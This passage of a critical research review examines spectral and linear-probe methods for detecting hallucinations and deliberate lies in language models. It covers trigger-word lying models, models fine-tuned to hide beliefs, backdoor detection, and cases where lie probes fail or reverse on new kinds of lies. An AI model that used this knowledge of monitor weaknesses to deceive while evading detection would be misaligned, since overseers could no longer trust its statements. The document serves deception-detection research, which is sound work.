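| Highest output probability | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

In the largest model, EigenTrack beats cosine distance, which depends on direction, by only 0.4 points. Ettori trained EigenTrack on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text, which gave it a considerable advantage over the other methods, which saw no labelled examples of unfamiliar text. With the same labels, even a classifier that only counted words could probably tell the two apart. A better test would train the detector on one kind of unfamiliar text and test it on another.

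The legal queries were probably familiar to the models, although Ettori describes them as outside the training data. The European Union publishes its laws online, so the training data probably includes many of them. The highest score in this test, 95.8, came from LLaVa, a model that accepts images. Its familiar task was describing a photograph and its unfamiliar task was answering legal questions, so the detector only had to distinguish two very different tasks.

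Ettori also used EigenTrack to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It scored 89.4 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, against 87.1 for a method based on attention eigenvalues. Ettori produced the hallucinations by asking the model questions unrelated to the passage it was given, and the factual answers by asking questions that matched the passage. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise mismatched questions rather than wrong answers. The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, the perplexity of the model's own answer.

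Ettori gives two conflicting explanations for why EigenTrack works. One is that activations become more like random noise during a hallucination, and the other is that hallucinations add a few strong directions to the noise. Hallucinated answers had higher entropy, which seems to support the first, and larger leading eigenvalues, which seem to support the second. But an increase in total variance could explain both measurements, because the sum of leading eigenvalues isn't divided by the total variance. For example, if a spectrum changes from 8, 1, 1 to 10, 6, 4, the largest eigenvalue grows while its share falls from 80% to 50%.

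Performance was near chance after the first few tokens, rose most between 8 and 16 tokens, and levelled off after about 32. Ettori interprets this as an early warning of hallucination. However, the recurrent network takes one step per token, so it could also learn the length of an answer. If hallucinated and factual answers differ in length, the test needs to compare answers of equal length.

### How EigenScore works

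The best-known spectral method for detecting wrong answers is EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the idea that repeated samples should mean much the same thing if the model has learned the answer to a question, and should differ otherwise.

The method samples K answers to a question, usually ten. It takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer and puts these K vectors in the columns of a matrix Z. It then computes

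Σ = Zᵀ J Z

EigenScore = (1/K) × Σᵢ ln(λᵢ + α)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K matrix Σ, and α is 0.001. The small constant is necessary because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A higher score means more varied answers and so a greater suspected risk of error.

J subtracts from each vector the average of its own units, not the average answer as in the usual centring. One eigenvalue therefore mostly reflects what the answers have in common, although it contributes only one of the ten logarithms.

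Unlike effective rank, EigenScore also doesn't divide by the total variance. If the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 all shrink by a factor of 100, effective rank stays at 3.36, but their average logarithm falls from 0.52 to −4.09. EigenScore therefore avoids the problem in the example of metaphors about time, where effective rank gave a tight cluster of answers a high diversity. But EigenScore depends on the scale of the hidden states, so a threshold chosen for one layer or model won't suit another.

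When answers repeat exactly, EigenScore mostly counts how many different answers there are, not how often each one appears. Suppose each answer's vector has length 1 and different answers have perpendicular vectors. Ignoring J, the scores are:

| Ten sampled answers | EigenScore | Entropy of the answers (natural units) |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | −5.99 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | −5.31 | 0.33 |
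| Five of one, five of another | −5.20 | 0.69 |
| All different | 0.00 | 2.30 |

One stray answer in ten looks almost as uncertain as an even split, although the entropy of the even split is twice as high.

### Results and confounds

Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with simpler measures on four question-answering datasets. Length-normalised entropy averages the perplexity of the sampled answers, using logarithms. Lexical similarity measures how much their wording overlaps. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B:

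| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 68.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 83.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |

EigenScore was clearly better than perplexity on CoQA and SQuAD, which supply a passage to read and have longer answers. It did slightly worse on TriviaQA, even though perplexity needs only one answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's very short answers, where averaging over tokens loses little information. Another reason may be that short answers tend to repeat exactly, and EigenScore is insensitive to how often each answer appears.

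Each score compares right and wrong answers within one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain it, but answer length could explain part of it. One version of the test counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital is Paris", the overlap is only 0.4, so a right answer counts as wrong. Longer answers probably also vary more from sample to sample, which would raise EigenScore. A second version used a separate model to compare the meanings of the answer and the reference. It gave similar results but may also penalise extra words.

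Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation, because EigenScore gives each question one score, shared by all ten answers. The score therefore can't identify the right answer among them. The method may be detecting obscure questions, which is still useful for deciding when to distrust a model.

EigenScore also fails when a model repeats a mistake, since ten identical wrong answers get the lowest possible score. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues clip extreme activations in the second-to-last layer while the model generates its answers. This raised EigenScore's AUROC only from 79.3 to 80.4 on CoQA and from 75.9 to 76.5 on Natural Questions, so most such mistakes probably still go undetected.

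LLM-Check, a related method from 2024, avoids repeated sampling. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), it averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix for the tokens of a single answer. This average still depends on the answer's length. The product of the eigenvalues is the matrix's determinant, which equals the product, over tokens, of each vector's squared distance from the space that the earlier vectors span. That space grows with every token, so later tokens tend to lie closer to it and pull the average down.

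### EigenScore in a common test

The advantage over perplexity disappeared in *OpenHalDet*, a larger comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026). They ran 16 detectors on the same generated answers across 17 datasets, and a language model judged which answers were right. The AUROCs below are averages over question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labelled hidden states.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
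|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 62.0 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 65.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 66.1 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

EigenScore came last of these five in every model. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers would catch about 20% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 62, 39% at 76 and 48% at 81.

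The test was somewhat unfair to EigenScore. Xinyi Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states of an answer's tokens by default and sampled only five answers, at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues had found that the last token's state works better than an average, that performance improves up to about 15 samples, and that it drops at temperatures above 1. The small number of samples doesn't fully explain EigenScore's result, because lexical similarity used the same five answers and did slightly better.

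EigenScore did better on some other tasks, such as writing code. On that task it scored 72.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest of any detector, and was within 0.01 points of the highest on Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity scored 63.8 and 54.4 on the same two models. But EigenScore scored only 62.9 and 53.7 on the two Qwen models, so its advantage depends on the model.

Using directions in the hidden states to detect wrong answers helps only if the method has a good way of finding the right directions. SAPLMA had labels for 60% of each dataset, so its lead doesn't necessarily mean that these directions contain more information about correctness than the spread of sampled answers does. CCS and HaloScope, which look for an informative direction or subspace without such labels, scored 55.5 and 60.6 on question answering in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly below EigenScore. MIND, another hidden-state method that Xinyi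 Li and colleagues describe as unsupervised, scored 77.5.

### The spacing of attention eigenvalues

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, reports an unusually clear spectral difference between right and wrong answers, but it comes from attention weights and not from activations. Khazem averages the attention weights in each layer over its attention heads and makes the result symmetric, so that each pair of tokens has one weight. This gives a matrix A with one row and one column per token. The next step is to compute the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian

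L = D − A

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of A. This spectrum describes how attention connects the tokens, and it needn't change when the covariance of the hidden states does.

The main statistic is the average ratio of the smaller to the larger gap in each pair of adjacent gaps between eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 1, 2 and 4, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 0.5. Eigenvalues placed independently at random give an average of 0.386. The eigenvalues of large symmetric random matrices tend to be spaced apart, which makes the gaps more even and raises the average to 0.536.

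On HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the mean ratio across six models was 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones, so correct answers were closer to the random matrix. This is compatible with Ettori's claim that hallucinations look more like noise. That claim relies on the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how widely eigenvalues spread, while the ratio measures how evenly neighbouring eigenvalues are spaced.

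The spectral form factor captures similar information in a curve:

g(t) = |Σ exp(−itλₖ)|² / n²

Here n is the number of tokens. Khazem first rescales the eigenvalues so that neighbours are about 1 apart on average. Each eigenvalue contributes an arrow that rotates at its own speed, and g(t) measures how well the arrows line up after time t. If the eigenvalues tend not to be close together, g(t) dips, climbs and then levels off, but the climb is absent if their positions are independent.

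Khazem measured how far this curve lies from that of a random matrix and used the distance as a detector that needs no training labels. Its mean AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. But the relationship reversed on two sets of mathematics problems, where right answers lay further from the random matrix than wrong ones. A user would need some labelled answers from each new task to know which way to read the score, because reading it the wrong way would turn an AUROC of 0.71 into 0.29.

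A second version trains a classifier on the form factor and three quantities borrowed from thermodynamics. Its mean AUROC over six models and six datasets was 0.763, compared with 0.639 for perplexity and 0.739 for a trained classifier on four simpler measures of the attention graph. This comparison has a serious problem with length. One of the quantities, the free energy, is

F(β) = −(1/β) × ln Σ exp(−βλₖ)

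and the sum has one term per token. At β = 0.01, the lowest setting, doubling the number of tokens lowers F by about 69, while the average eigenvalue contributes at most 1. The classifier therefore gets the token count almost directly, and Khazem reports no control for it.

Answer length matters particularly on HaluEval. Its right answers are mostly short phrases from an older dataset, while a language model wrote the hallucinated ones, often as full sentences. Khazem does not make clear whether the experiment used these texts or fresh answers from each model. If it used these texts, length alone might distinguish many of the right answers from the hallucinated ones. The gap ratio depends less directly on length, but Khazem warns that it becomes noisy for answers of fewer than about 16 tokens.

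Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The full classifier's mean AUROC is 0.763 in the main comparison but 0.798 in the tests that remove one component at a time. A classifier trained only on Llama 3 8B reached 0.840 on competition mathematics when applied to five other models, while classifiers trained on each model's own answers averaged 0.683 on the same problems. Training on the model being tested should normally help, so this gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on the transfer results.

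### Latent reasoning

Huginn-3.5B reasons by passing its hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly, 32 times by default, before it produces an answer, whereas most language models write out intermediate steps. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) measured the hidden states after each pass on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. They had one vector per answer token, so they could compute a spectrum from a single answer.

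Right answers had higher matrix entropy but lower effective rank than wrong ones, and the gap grew over the later steps. Du and colleagues interpret this as richer information with less noise. However, their entropy uses eigenvalues and their effective rank uses singular values, and these two versions of the measure can easily move in opposite directions:

| Eigenvalues | Exponential of matrix entropy | Effective rank from singular values |
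|---|---|---|
| 9, then nine of 1 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 9, 9, then a hundred of 0.02 | 4.1 | 57.3 |

The first spectrum resembles the pattern for right answers, and the second resembles the pattern for wrong ones. They differ by a long tail of tiny eigenvalues. Describing this difference doesn't require calling the tail noise or the rest of the spectrum information.

An answer with more tokens can have a spectrum with a longer tail. If wrong answers tend to be longer, that could explain their higher effective rank, though not their lower entropy. Du and colleagues don't report a control for length.

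Differences between problems are a bigger concern. Du and colleagues computed the statistics over all the answers in a dataset, and right and wrong answers mostly came from different problems. On a mathematics test set of 1,000 problems, the model's sampled answers were all wrong on 454 problems, all right on 486, and mixed on only 60. A statistic that merely separated easy problems from hard ones would therefore appear to detect mistakes very well.

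The same concern applies to the classifier that Du and colleagues trained on the full hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.987 on these mathematics problems, 0.807 on programming and 0.671 on common-sense questions. But they also used it to choose among 20 answers to the same problem, which rules out differences between problems as an explanation. On the mathematics set, this raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. The highest possible accuracy was 54.6%, because on most problems the 20 answers were either all right or all wrong. The classifier achieved about 70% of the possible gain, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about whether a particular answer is right.

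That evidence concerns full vectors, including their directions. Two label-free scores based on how the hidden states change from step to step gave 51.0% and 51.6%, no better than taking a single answer. Du and colleagues didn't try choosing answers by matrix entropy or effective rank. Testing this on the 60 mixed problems, with answers of similar length, would show whether either statistic detects wrong answers rather than hard questions.

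## Do they detect deception?

A false answer can be a lie, a mistake or a guess, and the words can be the same in each case. Under a common definition, used in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. To test for belief, researchers usually ask the model the same question under a neutral prompt. If it answers correctly under that prompt but differently when it has a reason to mislead, it probably represents the second answer as false. A mistaken model represents its wrong answer as true, and a model that is guessing doesn't clearly represent its answer as true or false.

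Role-play is harder to classify because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model prompted to play a part may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its statement isn't a lie.

Random sampling can also produce a false answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, about one sampled answer in ten will be wrong, even though the model favours the right answer every time. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) therefore looks at which answer the model's scores favour as well as which one it output. Shkolnikov also asks whether the model favours a falsehood because it misleads someone. In a simulated trading game, denying an insider trade protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. A model that is merely unreliable should make both errors, while one that lies for gain should mostly deny trades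 it made.

### Residual rank

The most direct test of a spectral sign of lying comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. The claim is that a model's hidden states have a more spread-out spectrum when it lies than when it is simply wrong. The measure, residual rank, comes from the singular values σ of the matrix of token vectors for one text:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

It is the share of the singular-value total that lies outside the eight largest, averaged over layers. The formula doesn't subtract the mean.

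Nyoma first fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer simple questions correctly, but to answer them wrongly when a trigger word came before the question. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers and never saw the trigger. The idea is that the first model knows the truth and suppresses it, while the naive liar has no truth to suppress. These are the average residual ranks on new questions:

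| Condition | Trigger word | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Triggered lie | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | No | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The naive-liar control does establish something useful, which is that giving a wrong answer doesn't by itself raise residual rank. The naive liar's values are almost the same as the honest model's. (In GPT-2 medium they are slightly lower, although Nyoma states that they are higher at both sizes.)

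Only the lying condition has the trigger word in its prompt, so the control doesn't show that a conflict with known facts, rather than the word itself, raises residual rank. Two more runs would separate these explanations, one of the naive liar with the trigger word added and one of the first model with a harmless extra word in the same place.

It is also unclear whether either model fits its description. The naive liar started as an ordinary GPT-2, which may already have encoded some of the right answers. The triggered model may have learned to give a wrong answer when it sees the trigger word, without representing that answer as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

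### How much comes from length?

Residual rank depends heavily on the number of tokens. If all the singular values are equal, a text of T tokens has a residual rank of 1 − 8/T when T is between 8 and the layer's width. That is 0.60 for 20 tokens and 0.80 for 40, regardless of the text's content.

Residual rank is especially sensitive to added tokens when prompts are very short. A ten-token prompt has only two singular values outside the top eight. Suppose its residual rank is 0.076, as in the honest condition, and a trigger word adds tokens that each contribute another singular value the same size as those two. Two extra tokens would raise the residual rank to 0.141 and three would raise it to 0.171, compared with the 0.165 measured for triggered lies. Nyoma doesn't give the lengths of the GPT-2 prompts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that residual rank could double without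 deception.

### Lies from instruction-following models

Nyoma then tested three models that had no special training to lie. A role-play instruction told the model that the right answer was wrong in this story and that it should stay in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that the model got right when asked plainly and wrong in the role-play, and compared the two answers for each fact.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
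|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 34 of 34 |

These results are perfectly consistent, but each lie prompt used the same role-play template and each honest prompt was a short, direct question. If the template raises residual rank by roughly the same amount each time, every pair will differ in the same direction. The reported p-value for Phi-3, 6 × 10⁻¹¹, is the probability of getting 34 heads in 34 tosses of a fair coin. It rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

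The pairs also make the task easier than real monitoring. The method assumes that one of two answers is a lie and labels the one with the higher residual rank as the lie. Someone with both prompts could instead check which one asks for a lie.

Nyoma ran several controls, the most important of which was for prompt length. For 20 geography questions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the shorter prompt in each pair with a repeated "Note:" until both had the same number of tokens. This raised the honest prompts' average from 0.160 to 0.179, closing only about a quarter of the gap to the lies' average of 0.238. The lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs.

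But repeating a word adds tokens without adding much variety. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens whose vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another, so its residual rank is 0.60. Adding 20 more such vectors raises this to 0.80. Adding 20 copies of a single new vector lowers it to 0.53, because the copies lie along one direction and produce one large singular value. The hidden states of repeated copies of "Note:" differ somewhat because their positions and contexts differ, but they vary far less than those of the words in a story. A better control would use the same role-play template to request the true answer.

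In another experiment, the model played a bluffing game in which it had to make the user believe something false, and it made up its own lies instead of being given a false answer. The honest version asked it to help a teammate, in a prompt of nearly the same length. Lies again scored higher in every pair, 24 of 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 11 for Phi-3. This is the strongest result in the paper, because neither length nor a supplied falsehood easily explains it. However, the two prompts still differ in wording. Qwen2.5-7B lied on only 24 of the 35 facts and Phi-3 on only 11. If either model told the truth on some of the other facts despite the bluffing instruction, comparing those answers with its lies would be a better test, because both would come from the same instruction.

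Telling the model to make its lies sound natural raised residual rank further. Because this prompt was also longer, Nyoma claims only that the instruction didn't make the lies undetectable with this measure.

Uncertainty can raise residual rank too. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, made-up answers to questions the model couldn't answer had an average residual rank of 0.208, versus 0.176 for the honest answers they were compared with. Residual rank separated lies from made-up answers more clearly in the two larger models, and completely in Phi-3. But a spread-out spectrum isn't specific to lying, since *D-Score* (2026) uses a similar count of large singular values to flag hallucinations.

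Wrong answers alone don't raise residual rank, but prompts that ask for lies raised it in every model tested. Token count doesn't fully explain the difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B. None of the experiments separates the effect of lying from the effect of the words that prompted it. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to replicate the results yet, and Nyoma didn't test models larger than 7 billion parameters or models trained to keep their residual rank low.

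### Linear probes

Most research on detecting lies uses directions instead of spectra. A linear probe scores a response by the position of its activations along one learned direction. Activations usually vary too little along that direction to change a spectral statistic much.

The best-known example is a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on activations from factual statements, with prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe reportedly detected at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary responses. The released code had set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe detected 73.2% of lies on a role-playing dataset.

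They then ran a much broader test. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each of 31 models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For lies that come from training, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One kind believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine verb forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

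The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

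Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so they ranked lies above honest answers somewhat better than chance, but the threshold no longer separated the two well. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

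The failures are only partly due to training. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the first probe again scored at chance, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The first probe apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie at all, and the second detects it less well after fine-tuning.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also found that probes did worse on new types of lies. They trained the probes on lies that a prompt had requested. With the most data and access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the same type of lie and 0.67 on other types. The researchers suggest that the probes may partly detect the instruction to lie, which the probes never saw as text but which can still affect the hidden states. When the probes had access to hidden states, adding more training examples slightly lowered their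 average score on new types of lies.

Goyal and colleagues also include a baseline that spectral studies should copy: a probe given only the text of the question and the reply. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. A high score from activations is impressive only if it is clearly higher than the text-only score.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show that a probe can even rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. They trained a logistic probe on one set of lies and tested it on four other sets from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For comparison, they trained a new probe on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

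| Type of lie | AUROC, probe trained on other lies | AUROC, probe trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing hazardous information | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. The second column suggests that the activations separate lies from honest answers of each type, but along different directions. The result in the third row also depends on uncertain labels. When Cooney and colleagues checked a Llama model's answers on that dataset, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers.

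In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for several directions within one model. They trained a classifier, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The number of useful directions ranged from 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in two larger models. Their best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but in models with 1.5 billion parameters their probes did no better than chance. Nyoma reports perfect separation at that size. The tasks differ, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the wording of the prompts made Nyoma's task easy.

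Nyoma also trained linear probes, and their results make the problem with prompts clearer. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B transferred to Phi-3 with an AUROC of 0.96. When Nyoma padded the prompts with filler text, the AUROC fell to nearly zero, meaning the probe's ranking had almost completely reversed. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the filler, so Nyoma treats this case as unresolved. With padding, transfer between Qwen2.5 and a third model, SmolLM2, still gave AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90.

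The directions of greatest variance in a model's activations are not a reliable substitute for a trained probe. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict a model's instructed "true" or "false" answer from its activations across several datasets. Principal component analysis, which plots the activations along the leading eigenvectors, separated truthful from deceptive cases on carefully constructed data but failed on more complex datasets. If the leading eigenvectors don't separate the two, there is little reason to expect their eigenvalues to.

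### Changing the features behind secrecy

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) changed the activations of Qwen3-4B rather than only probing them. A transcoder is a small network that imitates a feed-forward block and breaks its computation into interpretable features. The researchers traced which features led from words such as "hidden" to the model's output, then strengthened or reversed those features to see if the output changed.

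In one test, the model was given a random word, told to keep it hidden, and then asked for it. Reversing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret. Reversing just two of these features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the same effect. Other pairs from the ten succeeded 45.8% of the time on average.

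Strengthening the features worked much less well. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where the model had previously revealed it, but also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept the word secret. Strengthening the features therefore doesn't consistently increase secrecy. Some success was also guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the features partly for their ability to change the output.

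Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information at the user's request, so "I can't tell you that" counts as deceptive even though it is true. Their results are decent evidence that specific features affect whether this model withholds information, but they don't show how to detect a false statement.

Nyoma tried a similar intervention on actual false answers, using the average difference between lying and honest activations. Adding this difference to honest runs produced incoherent outputs in all eight cases. These outputs seemed at first to be lies, but none contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the difference from lying runs never restored the truth. A direction can therefore detect lies well in a particular dataset without being what makes the model lie.

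### Spectral signatures of poisoned data

An older method, called spectral signatures, did find deliberately hidden behaviour. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced it in 2018 to detect backdoors in image classifiers. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a chosen wrong label, so the trained network assigns that label to any image with the mark. Tran and colleagues collected a network's activations for all the training images with one label, subtracted the mean, and found the direction of greatest variance. They scored each image by its squared position along that direction, removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the network.

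Suppose that 5% of the images under a label are poisoned, that poisoning shifts an image's activations by 10 units along one direction, and that the activations would otherwise have a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions. The shift adds 4.75 to the variance along its direction, and the participation ratio falls from 100 to 83. That drop doesn't show which images are poisoned, but projecting each image's activations onto the leading direction does, because the poisoned images lie on average 9.5 units from the mean and the clean ones lie about half a unit away on the other side, with a standard deviation of 1.

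The eigenvalues therefore contributed little to detecting the poisoned images. The method needed the leading eigenvector and each example's position along it. It also needed the poisoned images to form a group large and distinct enough to pull the leading eigenvector towards them. The reversed probes in Mistral suggest that lies need not form such a group.

### Deception without instructions

Nearly all of these tests use models that were instructed or trained to lie. Lies that a model produces without such instructions or training are much harder to collect. When Nyoma tried to make a Qwen model abandon correct answers using only social pressure, the model did so on 1 of 27 facts.

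*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception on harmless questions and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of it. As the tasks became harder, inconsistent answers formed a distinct cluster on plots of the leading principal components, but only in models that scored high on the paper's measure of deceptive behaviour. The plots show where the answers fall, but not how many dimensions they occupy. Harder questions also produce more ordinary mistakes, so the cluster may reflect errors rather than deception.

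*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a useful comparison. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises the user for a colleague's work, without instructing them to favour either choice. When the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning for the same dilemma, recommendations to deceive changed to honest ones far more often than the reverse.

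Yuan and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, hidden states just before a deceptive choice had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with one another, compared with 0.94 for those before an honest choice. If every vector had length one, the total variance would be about 0.12 for deceptive states and 0.06 for honest ones, or twice as large, but the effective rank of deceptive states could still be higher or lower than that of honest states. Yuan and colleagues compared states from different dilemmas and didn't compute a spectrum. They also measured whether the model recommends deception to someone else, which differs from asserting something it represents as false.

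### A decisive test

A better experiment would sample several answers to exactly the same prompt and compare the truthful ones with the false ones. The prompt would give the model a reason to mislead, as in the bluffing game, without supplying a false answer. The researchers would use questions that the model reliably gets right under neutral prompts, and keep only those that produced both truthful and false answers.

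Identical prompts create a new problem if the answer is a single word, because the model's state just before the answer is then the same in every sample and only chance decides whether it tells the truth. The model should therefore reason before it answers, so that different samples can reach different states. When it commits to an answer, the researchers would check which answer it scores highest. Samples in which the true answer scored highest but the model happened to output a false one would form a separate group.

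The spectrum should cover only the tokens the model generates, since the prompt's hidden states are the same in every sample. Truthful and false answers also need to be equally long, or at least cover the same range of lengths. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes a suitable correction for hallucination detectors. It sorts answers into length groups narrow enough that a detector's score is almost unrelated to length within each group, then compares right and wrong answers only within groups. This works poorly when the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap little, as on HaluEval. In a deception experiment, researchers could keep sampling until they had truthful and false answers of the same length.

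Researchers would also need to compare lies with sincere mistakes on questions the model can't answer correctly, and with false statements in open fiction. If residual rank rises as much in those cases as it does for lies, it isn't specific to lying. Another version of the game could reward the truth, to test whether the model favours falsehoods only when they are rewarded.

The researchers would fix the layer, the formula and the expected direction of the effect on one set of questions, then test them on new questions with a different reason to lie. With 100 pairs, the lie would usually score higher in 40 to 60 by chance alone. Residual rank should also outperform simple measures of the same answers, such as the number of distinct words, perplexity and the output of a text-only classifier. A linear probe trained on the first set would test whether the hidden states contain information about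 lying. If the probe worked on the new pairs but the lie had the higher residual rank in only about 50 of the 100, that information would be in the directions of the hidden states rather than in their spectrum.
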